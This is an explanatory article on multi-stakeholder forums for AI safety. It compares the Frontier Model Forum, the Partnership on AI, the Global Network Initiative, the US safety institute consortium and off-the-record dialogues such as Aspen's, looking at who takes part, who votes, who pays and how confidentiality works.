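# Multi-stakeholder forums for AI safety

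## What a multi-stakeholder forum on AI safety is

A multi-stakeholder forum is a standing body or recurring meeting in which companies, governments and civil society all take part. Participants in forums on AI safety mostly discuss frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the serious harm these models could do, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. They also share information about these risks. Some forums also write guidance or give companies a place to announce voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires.

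Despite its name, the Frontier Model Forum is an industry body. Its only members are AI companies, whose representatives govern it, and governments and civil society deal with it from outside. It is still relevant because it does much of the work that forums of companies, governments and civil society set out to do.

### What each group brings

Companies bring the models and the staff who understand them, while governments can pass laws, demand documents or impose fines. Nanjira Sambuli, a researcher on technology and governance, wrote in the Carnegie Council's *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI* (2021) that every group can claim to represent people in some way, but only states have the authority to carry out and enforce what a meeting decides.

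Civil society means non-profit groups, unions, campaigners and community bodies that belong to neither government nor business. These groups speak for people who are affected by AI but don't build or regulate it. *The AI Action Summit and beyond*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, credits them with "grassroots perspectives" that connect governance to the lives of diverse populations. They can also criticise companies and ministries in public more readily than officials and executives, who have to keep working together. Sambuli doubted that the groups that attend are well placed to speak for affected people. She wrote that they are usually large international organisations with offices in capital cities, and that local groups may know better what is happening in their communities.

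Academics are a separate group here, though hosts (the organisations that set the agenda, invite participants and run the meeting) often merge them with civil society. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) attendee list for the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park has 46 organisations under "Academia and civil society". More than a third were universities or university institutes, and one was the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which the British state funds. Counting all 46 as civil society would considerably overstate its presence.

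The groups depend on one another. According to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), states rely on companies' technical capability and researchers' knowledge when they make policy, while companies depend on national policy and public trust. The paper also describes this dependence as a source of difficulty, because groups with different resources and priorities constrain one another and are hard to coordinate.

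### Why anyone convenes them

A few companies hold most of the evidence about frontier AI. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed in internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that they keep much of this information private. Outsiders cannot easily produce the evidence themselves, because a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell, so researchers with access only to the public products are testing weaker models.

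Access to a model would close only part of the gap. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a study of what people need when they take AI companies to court, lists seven things that developers have and their opponents lack, including the model, the data, documents recording design decisions, usage logs and analysis tools. Disputes have centred on the model and increasingly on the data, but according to the study, these do not determine how a system behaves. A regulator or campaigner who wants to know what went wrong will probably need the logs and internal documents as well.

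AI companies can end up knowing more than outsiders without anyone acting in bad faith. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that such a gap can open whenever an industry studies the effects of its own technology, because only insiders see the data. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep training data private, including security and intellectual property, but secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. In a forum, a company can share what it knows with a limited group on agreed terms, instead of staying silent or publishing everything.

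Governments have a further reason to attend, since talking to the companies is an easy way to become better informed before deciding whether to act. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may adopt measures that are ineffective or harmful, while officials who wait for proof may leave the public exposed. Models improve from month to month, but major legislation takes years.

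A forum appeals to companies partly because their rivals take part. A developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to one that does not, but the risk is smaller if all of them adopt the same precaution. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence on how well these work over the long term.

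The case for forums is that some people know things about AI systems that others need to know. But researchers still cannot reliably explain why a model produces a particular output, and tests before release do not reliably predict how it will behave afterwards. A forum would not solve these problems even if every company shared everything it knew, because nobody has the answers.

### From internet governance to Bletchley

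Multi-stakeholder forums came to AI from internet governance. In 2005, governments at a UN summit in Tunis adopted the Tunis Agenda, which defined internet governance as the work of governments, the private sector and civil society "in their respective roles". Those roles were unequal. States had sovereign authority over policy, while the private sector had a role in the technical and economic fields and civil society had one "especially at community level". The agenda also asked the UN Secretary-General to convene the Internet Governance Forum, a new body where all three groups could discuss policy.

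The UN General Assembly made that forum permanent in December 2025, as CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports. The WSIS+20 review also kept the 2005 definition, according to CENTR's *What is Internet Governance?*. Sambuli wrote in 2021 that many people saw the forum as a mere talking shop. In her view, the multi-stakeholder method had often worked well for narrow tasks such as setting technical standards, but ethics and rights were harder because the participants arrived with different political ideas.

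People who run such processes know about that difficulty. For her study of AI-generated media, *Regulating Reality*, Leibowicz (2025) adopted the definition of a multi-stakeholder process used by ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet domain names. The definition includes cooperation and a common goal, but it also requires that participants "consciously deal with power and conflict". A friendly meeting at which nobody mentions who holds the power would not meet that definition.

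The first prominent multi-stakeholder AI body was the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft launched on 28 September 2016. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, DeepMind co-founder Suleyman (2016) presented it as a place for open discussion of the benefits and challenges of AI. It soon added non-profits to its board, and Leibowicz counted more than 120 partner organisations, from the American Civil Liberties Union to OpenAI. She also noted that its closeness to industry frustrated some critics, but she thought this tension was typical of multi-stakeholder work and made the organisation more worth studying. She had worked on the Partnership's projects, which gave her unusual access but also a reason to think well of it.

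On 26 July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. In their joint announcement (Anthropic, 2023), they called it "a new industry body" and used the term "multi-stakeholder" only for other efforts, such as the Partnership on AI. Membership was limited to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, though the founders planned to consult civil society and governments on the forum's design. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, called it a trade organisation, under a headline suggesting that it might be the first true AI lobby. The Forum says that it does not lobby.

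Then, on 1 and 2 November, the British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the first of four such summits held by February 2026. According to the chair's statement, the countries present agreed that no single part of society could deal with the effects of frontier AI alone. They also agreed that those developing the most capable systems had a particularly strong responsibility.

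### Five kinds of forum

People use "forum" for at least five arrangements, and they differ most plainly in where they put each of the three groups.

| Kind | Example | Companies | Governments | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-record dialogue | Aspen Institute dialogues | Invited | Invited | Invited |
| Industry body that consults outsiders | Frontier Model Forum | Members | Consulted | Consulted |
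| Mixed-membership organisation | Partnership on AI | Partners, with board seats | Not among the partner groups | Partners, with board seats |
| Government-run consortium or drafting process | EU code of practice | Contribute | Run it | Contributes |
| Intergovernmental summit | Bletchley, 2023 | Invited | Host it and sign its text | Invited |

An off-the-record dialogue usually runs under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they heard but not reveal who said it or who was there. The Aspen Institute, a US non-profit, hosts such meetings. Not all closed meetings include companies, governments and civil society. In New Delhi in February 2026, two organisations held a closed event for academics, think tanks, civil society and researchers. Only the much larger gathering they held the next day was multi-stakeholder in the full sense, because companies and governments also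 joined. Sarkar, who works for one of the organisers, describes both events in *Multistakeholderism in AI Governance* (2026).

The Partnership on AI falls short of the full definition for a different reason. Its *Transparency and Governance* lists technology companies, civil society organisations and academic institutions in describing the Partnership's origins, but no governments. By contrast, the AI Governance Alliance has more than 200 members from industry, academia, civil society and government, according to the World Economic Forum's *Responsible AI governance can be achieved through multistakeholder collaboration*.

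In a government-run process, officials ask the other groups to help produce something specific. The European Commission, for example, organised the drafting of a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can follow the measures in such a code to show that they meet a legal duty. In the United States, the AI Safety Institute set up five working groups, and Leibowicz notes that one dealt with AI-generated content. The institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

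A private channel, meaning direct dealings between an AI company and a government with no civil-society participant, falls outside all five kinds. Companies have used such channels to give governments pre-release access to models.

### Four questions for telling them apart

Since names mislead, it is more useful to ask four things about any forum.

An invitation to speak gives a group less influence than a vote, and a vote is less useful to a group that cannot afford to attend. Carnegie Council author Sambuli put the number of non-binding governance schemes for technology at around 600 in 2021, so choosing which to join could be a full-time job. If a company pays for other participants to attend, they are unlikely to stray far from its interests, and participants who look varied may share one opinion. At worst, the forum is captured, meaning that it comes to serve the industry it was meant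 to guide or oversee.

Companies, academics and civil society all attended the Bletchley summit, but only governments, 28 of them, signed the declaration, as a minister told the UK Parliament. The other attendees had a chance to influence the wording, but the declaration was the governments' text.

A forum may publish its full proceedings, a summary without names, or nothing. Confidentiality can make participants speak more frankly, but it also takes away civil society's main source of influence, public criticism, because campaigners have promised not to repeat what they heard.

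Often the only consequence of breaking a promise is bad publicity. A code of practice can have more force, because a regulator may consider a company's failure to follow it when judging whether the company has met its legal duty. A self-regulatory organisation, which an industry runs or funds to set rules for its own members, may have power to punish them. Sambuli saw a drawback in leaving the consequences vague, because larger governments and companies can take the real decisions in more exclusive settings if a forum cannot enforce anything.

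The Internet Governance Forum does well on participation and openness, but it is weaker on producing texts and has no way to deal with broken promises. All stakeholders may attend, and under the Tunis Agenda the forum must publish its proceedings. It can make recommendations only "where appropriate", and the same agenda made it non-binding and gave it "no oversight function".

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body rather than a forum shared by industry, government and civil society. Member companies fund it through their fees and fill its operating board, so they control what it writes and publishes. Governments and civil society may advise it and receive information from it, but within it they have no vote and no power to penalise a member that breaks a promise.

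## Who gets a seat, who votes and who pays

The Frontier Model Forum's rules cover only companies. The Partnership on AI, the Global Network Initiative and the US government's AI safety consortium all admit civil society groups but give them very different amounts of influence.

### Six companies, six directors

The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in May 2024. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, named the same six companies in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a US House subcommittee.

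A member of the Frontier Model Forum must be able to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, whether on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities. A model released in June can therefore be weaker than one released that January and still count, as long as it outperforms everything that was already in wide use the previous June. The Forum made the definition loose so that companies somewhat behind the leader could contribute.

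The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* also sets conditions on a company's conduct. An applicant must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. It must show that its safety reviews may lead it to delay or suspend a release, and that it supports outside evaluations and independent research on the social effects of AI. It must also take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for its safety work for at least three years.

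These conditions would keep out a developer that denied the risks or had no review process. They are less demanding about results, since a company could qualify even if its reviews had never stopped a release. A university or campaign group could not qualify, however much it knew about the risks, because it has no frontier model.

Each member company appoints one director, according to the Forum's first tax return, republished by Siviq, a website with data on US non-profits. Anthropic therefore has as many seats as Google. The return covers July 2023 to June 2024 and lists five voting directors, apparently Meserole and one person from each of the four founding companies. It classes four of the five as "independent", though all four worked for member companies. On this tax form, the word means roughly that the Forum does not pay them or do business with them. The Forum also reported that nobody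 outside the board had to approve its decisions.

By the time of the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), each of the six companies had a representative on the board. Four of the representatives worked in policy or public affairs: Anthropic's head of global affairs, OpenAI's head of national security policy and their counterparts at Google DeepMind and Meta. Microsoft sent its chief responsible AI officer and Amazon a director from its cloud business. Policy and public affairs staff can probably commit their companies to a joint position more easily than a safety researcher could, but their job is also to look after the company's standing with governments.

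### A trade association that does not lobby

Under US tax law, the Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. These organisations advance the common interests of a line of business and may lobby almost without limit. A 501(c)(3) charity must serve the public and may do only a little lobbying.

The Forum's ban on lobbying is therefore its own choice, and its members could presumably reverse it. Its tax return is consistent with the ban, because the Forum ticked a box for organisations that spent between nothing and $2,000 on lobbying.

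The ban still leaves the Forum many ways to tell governments what it thinks. Meserole told the House subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policy measures, but he then advised lawmakers to build on existing channels for sharing information about AI threats "rather than creating entirely new channels". He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. US lobbying law does not count congressional committee testimony as lobbying, so he broke no rule, but a lawmaker could reasonably have taken his suggestions as policy advice from the industry. The Forum has also submitted comments to several US government consultations, including on the AI Action Plan in March 2025. The six companies can still lobby in their own names.

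### What became of the advisory board

When the Frontier Model Forum launched in July 2023, it said it would set up an advisory board "over the coming months" to help guide its strategy and priorities, with members from a diversity of backgrounds. That October the Forum hired Meserole from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and, Reuters (2023) reported, again said an advisory board would follow in the coming months.

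There is no sign that the Frontier Model Forum ever set up its planned advisory board. The Forum's *Publications* lists news from July 2023 to 2026, including new members, research grants and an agreement to share information, but no advisory board. The annual report of December 2025 names the company directors but no advisers. The Forum appears to have dropped the plan without announcing it.

Outside experts still take part in the Forum's work. Biosafety specialists, for example, have joined its regular working group on biological risks. They can improve a document on a subject the companies have chosen, but the advisory board was supposed to help choose the subjects. The board would have had no vote, though its members could have resigned publicly if the companies ignored them.

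### The Partnership on AI and the Access Now resignation

The Partnership on AI has more than 150 member organisations in over 20 countries, according to its *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026). It is a 501(c)(3) charity. Its founding companies promised corporate and non-corporate members equal representation on the board. Technology companies have funded it from the start, and foundations have also given it grants.

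The Partnership also takes advice from people who do not sit on its board. Shortly before the Bletchley summit in 2023, it created a Policy Steering Committee. The Partnership on AI's *The AI Community Must Align on Safety* names 19 inaugural members. Five worked for Apple, Hugging Face, IBM, Mastercard and Microsoft. Others came from civil-society groups such as the Center for Democracy & Technology and WITNESS, and one was an OECD official. The Partnership said it had chosen them to produce "constructive disagreement". The Frontier Model Forum had promised something similar, though the Partnership's committee can only advise.

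Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020 despite civil society's equal representation on the board. In its resignation letter, it complained that civil society's role was shrinking. It had joined hoping to influence how companies behaved, but had not seen the Partnership change their attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, which the Partnership was never likely to back while Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft were members.

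One resignation does not prove that the Partnership had failed, and the groups that joined the steering committee three years later evidently thought it worth their time. But a larger share of the votes would not have answered Access Now's main complaint. The Partnership's board has no authority over what Amazon or Facebook does with its own products, so a campaign group could win every vote there without changing anything at the companies.

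In 2026, writing about its own forum in Geneva, the Partnership conceded that AI governance gatherings, "including our own", are often too costly for civil society and for participants from the Global South because hosts hold them in expensive cities that are hard to reach.

### Separate constituencies in the Global Network Initiative

Technology companies, human-rights groups, academics and investors set up the Global Network Initiative in 2008, before any of the AI bodies existed. It aims to protect privacy and free expression when governments order companies to censor material or hand over user data. Its members still belong to one of those four constituencies, each with its own seats on the board. Companies pay fees that rise with their revenue and agree to periodic assessments of whether they keep their commitments.

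The separate seats stop a host from filling the civil-society places with the groups it finds most agreeable. For the most important decisions, the organisation's charter also requires a large overall majority and a minimum level of support within each constituency, so companies cannot outvote the human-rights groups by recruiting more companies.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, still resigned in 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance by the National Security Agency. It no longer believed that the member companies were free to speak openly about what the US government required of them. No voting rule could have resolved its complaint or Access Now's.

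### The US consortium

The US AI Safety Institute Consortium began work in February 2024 with more than 200 members. NIST, the federal standards agency, set it up to develop methods and standards for measuring the safety of AI systems. Applicants told NIST what expertise, data or tools they could contribute, and those it accepted signed a cooperative research and development agreement. Under this kind of contract, a federal laboratory can supply staff, equipment and facilities but cannot give its partners money. Members therefore had to pay their own employees to take part in working groups, which was easier for a large company than for a small charity.

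The Frontier Model Forum announced in *FMF Joins USAISI Consortium as a Founding Member* that it had joined the consortium. Microsoft therefore took part both in its own name and through the Forum. At the launch, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo held a roundtable for consortium members. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo's AI Roundtable* names nine organisations that attended: seven companies, one university and EqualAI, a non-profit. The list shows which members met Raimondo, but it is a poor guide to the whole membership because the department had billed the event as a meeting with AI developers and deployers.

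NIST ran the consortium and decided what to publish. Members could contribute or leave, but they had no vote on its priorities. The terms changed after the 2024 election. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness and prioritized reducing "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI.

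### How voting rules change the result

Much depends on the voting rule, as a hypothetical 12-seat board illustrates. Companies hold six seats, civil-society groups four and academics two, and every member votes yes or no.

| Rule | Votes needed to pass | Companies can block with | Civil society can block with | Academics can block with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 7 of 12 | 6 votes | Not alone | Not alone |
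| Two-thirds majority | 8 of 12 | 5 votes | Not alone | Not alone |
| Majority within each group | 4 companies, 3 civil-society groups and 2 academics | 3 votes | 2 votes | 1 vote |

Under a simple majority, the six companies need one ally to pass anything. If one academic joins them, they have seven votes and can ignore all four civil-society members. Civil society and the academics also have six votes between them, so they need one company to vote with them. The companies may find it easier to stay together, however, because they belong to one industry and the other six members do not.

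Under a two-thirds majority rule, the companies need two allies to pass a proposal. Blocking one becomes easier for them, because it takes only five votes and they can succeed even if one company defects. Civil society still cannot block a proposal alone, because the companies and both academics together have exactly the eight votes needed to pass it. It can block if one academic joins it, so the two academics often decide the outcome despite having the fewest seats.

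Civil society can block a proposal on its own only if the rule requires a majority within each group. Two of its four members are then enough, because the other two are not a majority. Three companies can also block a proposal. So can one of the two academics, even if the other 11 members of the forum vote for it, because the remaining academic is not a majority.

The board could compromise between these rules by requiring two-thirds of all votes and at least half of each group's. A lone academic could no longer block a proposal, but both academics together could, as could three civil-society members, four companies or any five board members. This resembles the Global Network Initiative's approach. The rule protects each group from the others without giving every member a veto, but any such rule makes it harder to act, which favors those who prefer the status quo. Companies would benefit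 most from the veto if a proposal gave them a new safety duty.

The calculation also assumes that members vote as they think best. If a company funds one academic's laboratory, that academic may side with the companies, which could give them a simple majority.

### What industry money buys

The Frontier Model Forum took in $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Membership dues provided all but about $1,100 of the 2024 income. If the six members had shared the 2025 figure equally, each would have paid $500,000, which is very little compared with the cost of a frontier model. The companies also provide their staff's knowledge of how the models work and what went wrong in testing.

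Industry money has also paid for work that regulators and academics can use, not only the companies. The Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropic donors created the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme of research grants. One grant helped SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, build a 322-question test of whether an AI model can help someone solve practical problems in a virology laboratory. A government might have paid for the same research, but would first have had to find the budget and the specialists.

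The Forum depends on its member companies for money. If one left, the Forum could lose about a sixth of its income, while the company would save a sum it would hardly notice. The three-year commitment gives the staff some protection, but they understand the risk even if no member threatens to leave. Outsiders can't easily tell how much this affects their work. The Forum concentrates on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, and has published far less about the effects of AI on jobs or discrimination, although members must acknowledge "societal risks" to join. The companies may prefer subjects on which their interests and the public's mostly coincide, or they may be working on the dangers their own experts understand best.

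At first a separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed the AI Safety Fund, which put some distance between the companies and the researchers who might criticise their models. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing down, and that safeguard ended when the Forum, whose directors all come from AI companies, took over the fund itself. That November the Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for research on the risks of AI. Nothing suggests that it chose badly, but applicants had a new reason to wonder whether a harsh finding would hurt their chances of another grant.

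Foundations are the obvious alternative, and they already supply part of the fund's money. But some philanthropic funders also have ties to the industry. The fund's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt co-founded, and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.

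## Off-the-record dialogues run by the Aspen Institute and similar hosts

Much in an off-the-record dialogue depends on the choices the host makes before it begins, since participants don't vote.

### One meeting from start to finish

One example is the Forum for Cooperation on AI, founded in 2019 by the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels. According to Brookings, its dialogues bring together senior officials from Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, the UK and the US, along with experts from industry, civil society and academia. In November 2025 participants discussed data centres' energy use, and in March 2026 they discussed who gains from AI's economic growth.

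The dialogue of 23 July 2026 covered that summer's international AI meetings, including the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) contains the briefing that participants received beforehand and a summary of what they said. Kerry is one of the forum's leaders, so the hosts wrote both the briefing and the summary.

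The briefing describes what each summit produced and how US policy had changed since June. It ends with a reading list and five discussion questions. One is how global bodies should set priorities when governments put capacity-building first and most other groups put safety first. Another is what role "private-sector tech giants" should play in government-led economic security frameworks, which presumes that they should have one. The published briefing differs slightly from the version participants read, since it mentions EU rules that took effect on 2 August, ten days after they met.

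The participants spoke in two panels under the Chatham House Rule. They generally agreed that AI needs independent evaluators beyond government safety institutes. They also suggested separating what AI companies should tell the public from what they should tell only evaluators and official institutions. They disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously without evidence of artificial general intelligence. Several doubted that Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, had much to offer without a public roadmap.

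The summary attributes these views to "participants", "several" or "one speaker". "Several" could mean three academics or three governments, and a policymaker would want to know which. Tanner and colleagues disclose that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft give unrestricted money to Brookings, and say that no donation influenced their findings. But they do not name the participants, so readers cannot tell whether any of these donors attended or what they argued for.

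### Members of Congress in Italy and Spain

The Aspen Institute runs several kinds of meeting under different rules. According to the Aspen Institute's *Congressional Program*, one programme dates from 1983 and serves the US Congress. It takes money only from philanthropic foundations, not companies or governments, and the ethics committees of the House and Senate review its conferences in advance. The discussions are off the record, but the programme publishes a report after each conference.

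In April 2024, 22 members of Congress from both parties travelled to Bellagio, Italy, for three days of talks on AI. The Aspen Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names them all and the 12 experts who addressed them. Seven of the experts worked for companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and IBM. The others included a member of the European Parliament and the social scientist Alondra Nelson. None of the 12 came from a union, and the two speakers in the session on AI and jobs were executives at PepsiCo and the software company Autodesk.

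On a typical day the lawmakers questioned two experts at a time in the morning and continued over lunch. In the afternoon they could meet the experts individually for up to three hours. The hosts changed the dinner seating each night so that people would hear different views. On the last afternoon the lawmakers discussed what the week meant for US policy.

The published summary omits the speakers' names but includes much of the argument. Some experts criticised the computing thresholds in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, arguing that smaller models could also be dangerous. Participants disagreed about whether lawsuits were too slow and expensive to change companies' behaviour. One expert complained that "the tech companies dominate the conversation" and wanted more public money for research, since academics who depend on companies for computing power cannot easily hold them to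 account. Readers could sometimes guess who said what, because the agenda lists at most two speakers for each session. OpenAI's vice president for global affairs was also available for individual meetings, but the summary does not report what she discussed with lawmakers.

The programme held another AI conference in Málaga and Seville in May 2025. Representative Ted Lieu's request to attend, on the House Committee on Ethics' *Traveler Form* (2023), includes the agenda and a list of 21 House members Aspen invited. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was to speak about jobs and then give a talk of his own before dinner. The agenda also listed two policy staff from Google DeepMind, an adviser from the data and defence company Palantir, and a tour of Google's cybersecurity centre in Málaga.

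A grant from the Center for Responsible Innovation helped pay for the conference. Aspen told the committee that it chose the guests itself and that the center had no part in organising the event. The agenda still gave the center's president, Brad Carson, two speaking slots, including one in the closing session, where he was to offer recommendations for US policymakers. The ban on corporate money makes it harder for a company to buy a place, but foundations can have policy aims too. Outsiders can see the connection only because House rules require lawmakers to disclose who pays for their travel.

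### Aspen's closed groups

Aspen Digital, the institute's technology programme, runs a Global Cybersecurity Group of about 40 people from allied and like-minded countries. According to Aspen Digital, the group's chairs include the head of Singapore's cybersecurity agency, a senior Canadian official and the chief executive of the security company Rapid7. Its members include officials from Italy and Brazil, staff of Amazon and Nvidia, and several investors in security companies. Civil society groups, such as the Association for Progressive Communications, have a smaller presence. The Aspen Institute disclosed that the Verstandig Family Foundation, Craig Newmark Philanthropies and Omidyar Network supported the group in its early days.

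The group met privately in Tokyo in May 2026 to discuss advanced AI models and cybercrime, among other subjects. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office helped run the meeting. Aspen Digital (2026) announced that members from Amazon's cloud business, Google, Mastercard and the data-centre company CoreWeave would attend, and said it expected the talks to inform later policy recommendations.

Its 2026 meeting in New York led to two signed commentaries, which appear on Aspen Digital's *Cybersecurity* page. Lisa Fong proposed seven features for governing AI and cybersecurity. Narun Popattanachai argued that every major digital law should undergo a cybersecurity impact assessment and suggested five questions the assessment should answer. Both wrote for themselves, so the commentaries don't show whether the other participants agreed. The group has also issued joint work, including a January 2024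 paper for governments on regulating generative AI, according to Aspen Digital's *Global Cybersecurity Group Offers Government Guidance on Generative A.I. and Cybersecurity* (2024).

Aspen Digital has a separate US Cybersecurity Group. At its summer 2026 meeting, experts from technology companies and security executives were due to discuss how to disrupt online fraud, including fraud that uses AI. The moderator was John Carlin, a partner at the law firm Paul, Weiss who also advises Aspen Digital.

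Aspen Institute Germany and the German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank, hosted a lunch in Berlin on 6 October 2023. Jade Leung, then OpenAI's governance lead, discussed safeguards and regulation for frontier AI for an hour and a half under the Chatham House Rule. The event page names Leung and the moderator but gives no guest list, sponsor or report. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act two months later, and the public has no way to know whether any German officials took Leung's arguments back to their ministries.

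### Aspen's public events

Aspen also runs events that anyone can watch. More than 600 people attended the Aspen Security Forum in July 2026 and thousands followed it online, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *The Weekly Leaf* (2026). The speakers in its session on AI and national security were the Dutch justice minister, an Intel executive, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z and the president of the Hewlett Foundation, and viewers could quote them by name. The forum still holds some discussions off the record, including one with the US deputy national security adviser at its Washington edition in December 2025, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *The Weekly Leaf* (2025).

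The Aspen Cyber Summit, held in Washington in November 2026, is a similar public event for government, industry and civil society, but companies can sponsor this one. At one earlier summit, the hosts thanked sponsors including Google, Splunk, Capital One and Amazon's cloud business, and Aspen Digital said their support had helped it open the event to many civil-society groups. Corporate money may have made the audience more varied, but it also gave the host a reason to feel indebted to the sponsors.

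Hosts also need officials to keep attending. In July 2025 the Pentagon withdrew its speakers from the Aspen Security Forum. A spokesperson accused the event of promoting "the evil of globalism", according to Axios' *Pentagon abruptly withdraws from Aspen Security Forum* (2025). Aspen could not make the Pentagon return, so hosts like it have a reason to avoid offending whoever is in office.

### Simulations at the Ashby Workshops

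Fathom, a US non-profit that accepts no corporate donations, runs an annual meeting called the Ashby Workshops. The January 2025 meeting brought 180 leaders from government, business, academia and civil society to Middleburg, Virginia. They agreed most strongly that the United States must lead the world in AI and that the public needs education about it, according to Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2025). Many also wanted safeguards and testing requirements in place before the most extreme risks arrived.

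Participants disagreed more about the details. All of them thought the country needed more AI talent, for example, but some would have started with immigration reform and others with training Americans. Fathom acknowledged that its report did not cover conversations at dinner or in corridors, where many of the most valuable ideas had probably come up.

The 2026 workshops lasted three days and included union advocates and faith groups. In one of Fathom's exercises, participants played American and Chinese officials negotiating over AI. They found that they could not bargain until their own side had agreed on what it wanted. They also concluded that the US might do best to negotiate when it was ahead, since China would then have the most to gain from talks. The exercise is useful practice for American negotiators but weak evidence of what Beijing would do.

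In another exercise, participants considered a scenario in which AI could replace every worker by 2030. They began by discussing unemployment insurance and retraining, and ended up asking why people take part in the economy at all. A panel might never have reached that question, because each speaker can stick to a prepared position.

The 2026 meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, and Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) quotes people only with their explicit consent. The report could therefore name Anthropic as the source of the claim that Claude was doing all of the company's coding, up from 40–60% five months earlier. Consent lets readers see more, but it also lets speakers choose what becomes public. A company will probably approve a success story more readily than an admission of a problem.

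Fathom's report recommends that independent organisations verify AI systems and that researchers who test these systems receive legal protection. It does not give the number of participants who supported either idea. Some participants may have objected, and the host decided what the report included.

RAND, a research institute, and Sunnylands, a retreat centre in California, held a similar meeting in May 2026. Sunnylands (2026) listed national security officials from six federal agencies, senior congressional staff, researchers and AI company leaders. It mentioned no campaign groups or unions, so the retreat seems to have been closer to a private channel than a multi-stakeholder forum.

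### Talks between experts from rival countries

Governments sometimes rely on unofficial experts to explore subjects they are not ready to negotiate. Meetings of such experts from rival countries are called Track 2 dialogues, while Track 1 means official diplomacy. The participants are often academics and former officials who know how their governments think but cannot commit them to anything. Track 2 dialogues need not include companies or civil society, so most are not multi-stakeholder forums.

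Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have a long-running dialogue on AI and national security. One public result is Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast in which two of its fellows discuss the talks. According to Brookings, the dialogue has lasted because of mutual interest rather than trust, as both governments recognise that AI could make unintended escalation more likely.

The dialogue has also taken up new issues before either government had fully worked out its position. For instance, an American expert could suggest a limit on military AI, hear why the Chinese side would reject it, and revise the idea without either government having made an offer or been publicly refused. The most important result is probably what the experts tell officials when they get home, which outsiders cannot see.

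Other unofficial talks produce signed texts. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and signed a statement of "red lines" for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The statement did not bind any government or company, but the names of the scientists who signed it were public.

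### Does confidentiality help?

Supporters of the Chatham House Rule usually argue that it encourages candour. An official can try out an idea without journalists reporting it as government policy, and an employee of an AI company can admit a weakness without creating bad publicity that rivals could exploit. The rule also lets participants use what they hear, so a regulator who learns that companies seldom test for a particular danger can later ask them for their test results. She may not be free to do that if the host bans any use of the discussion.

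The July 2026 dialogue may support this argument, but its summary does not identify the critics, so readers cannot judge whether confidentiality made anyone more candid. Participants criticised Pax Silica at a forum that regularly includes US officials, and they called China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. A diplomat from an allied country might well have kept quiet about Pax Silica in public, but the critics may have been think-tank researchers, who routinely publish such opinions.

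It is also hard to hold people to what they say in private. A company's representative could support outside testing at a dialogue while the company's lobbyists oppose it in a legislature. A campaigner who attended could report that someone from an AI company supported testing, but she could not name the person or the company, so the company could ignore her.

Hosts differ a great deal in what they let outsiders know:

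| Meeting | Who took part | Who paid | What they said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspen Congressional Program, 2024 | Full list of names | Foundations only | Summary without speakers' names |
| Aspen Germany lunch, 2023 | Speaker and moderator only | Not stated | Nothing published |
| Forum for Cooperation on AI, July 2026 | No names | Brookings discloses four company donors | Summary without speakers' names |
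| Ashby Workshops, 2026 | Types of participant and a few organisations | Philanthropists, whom the report does not name | Report with quotations by consent |

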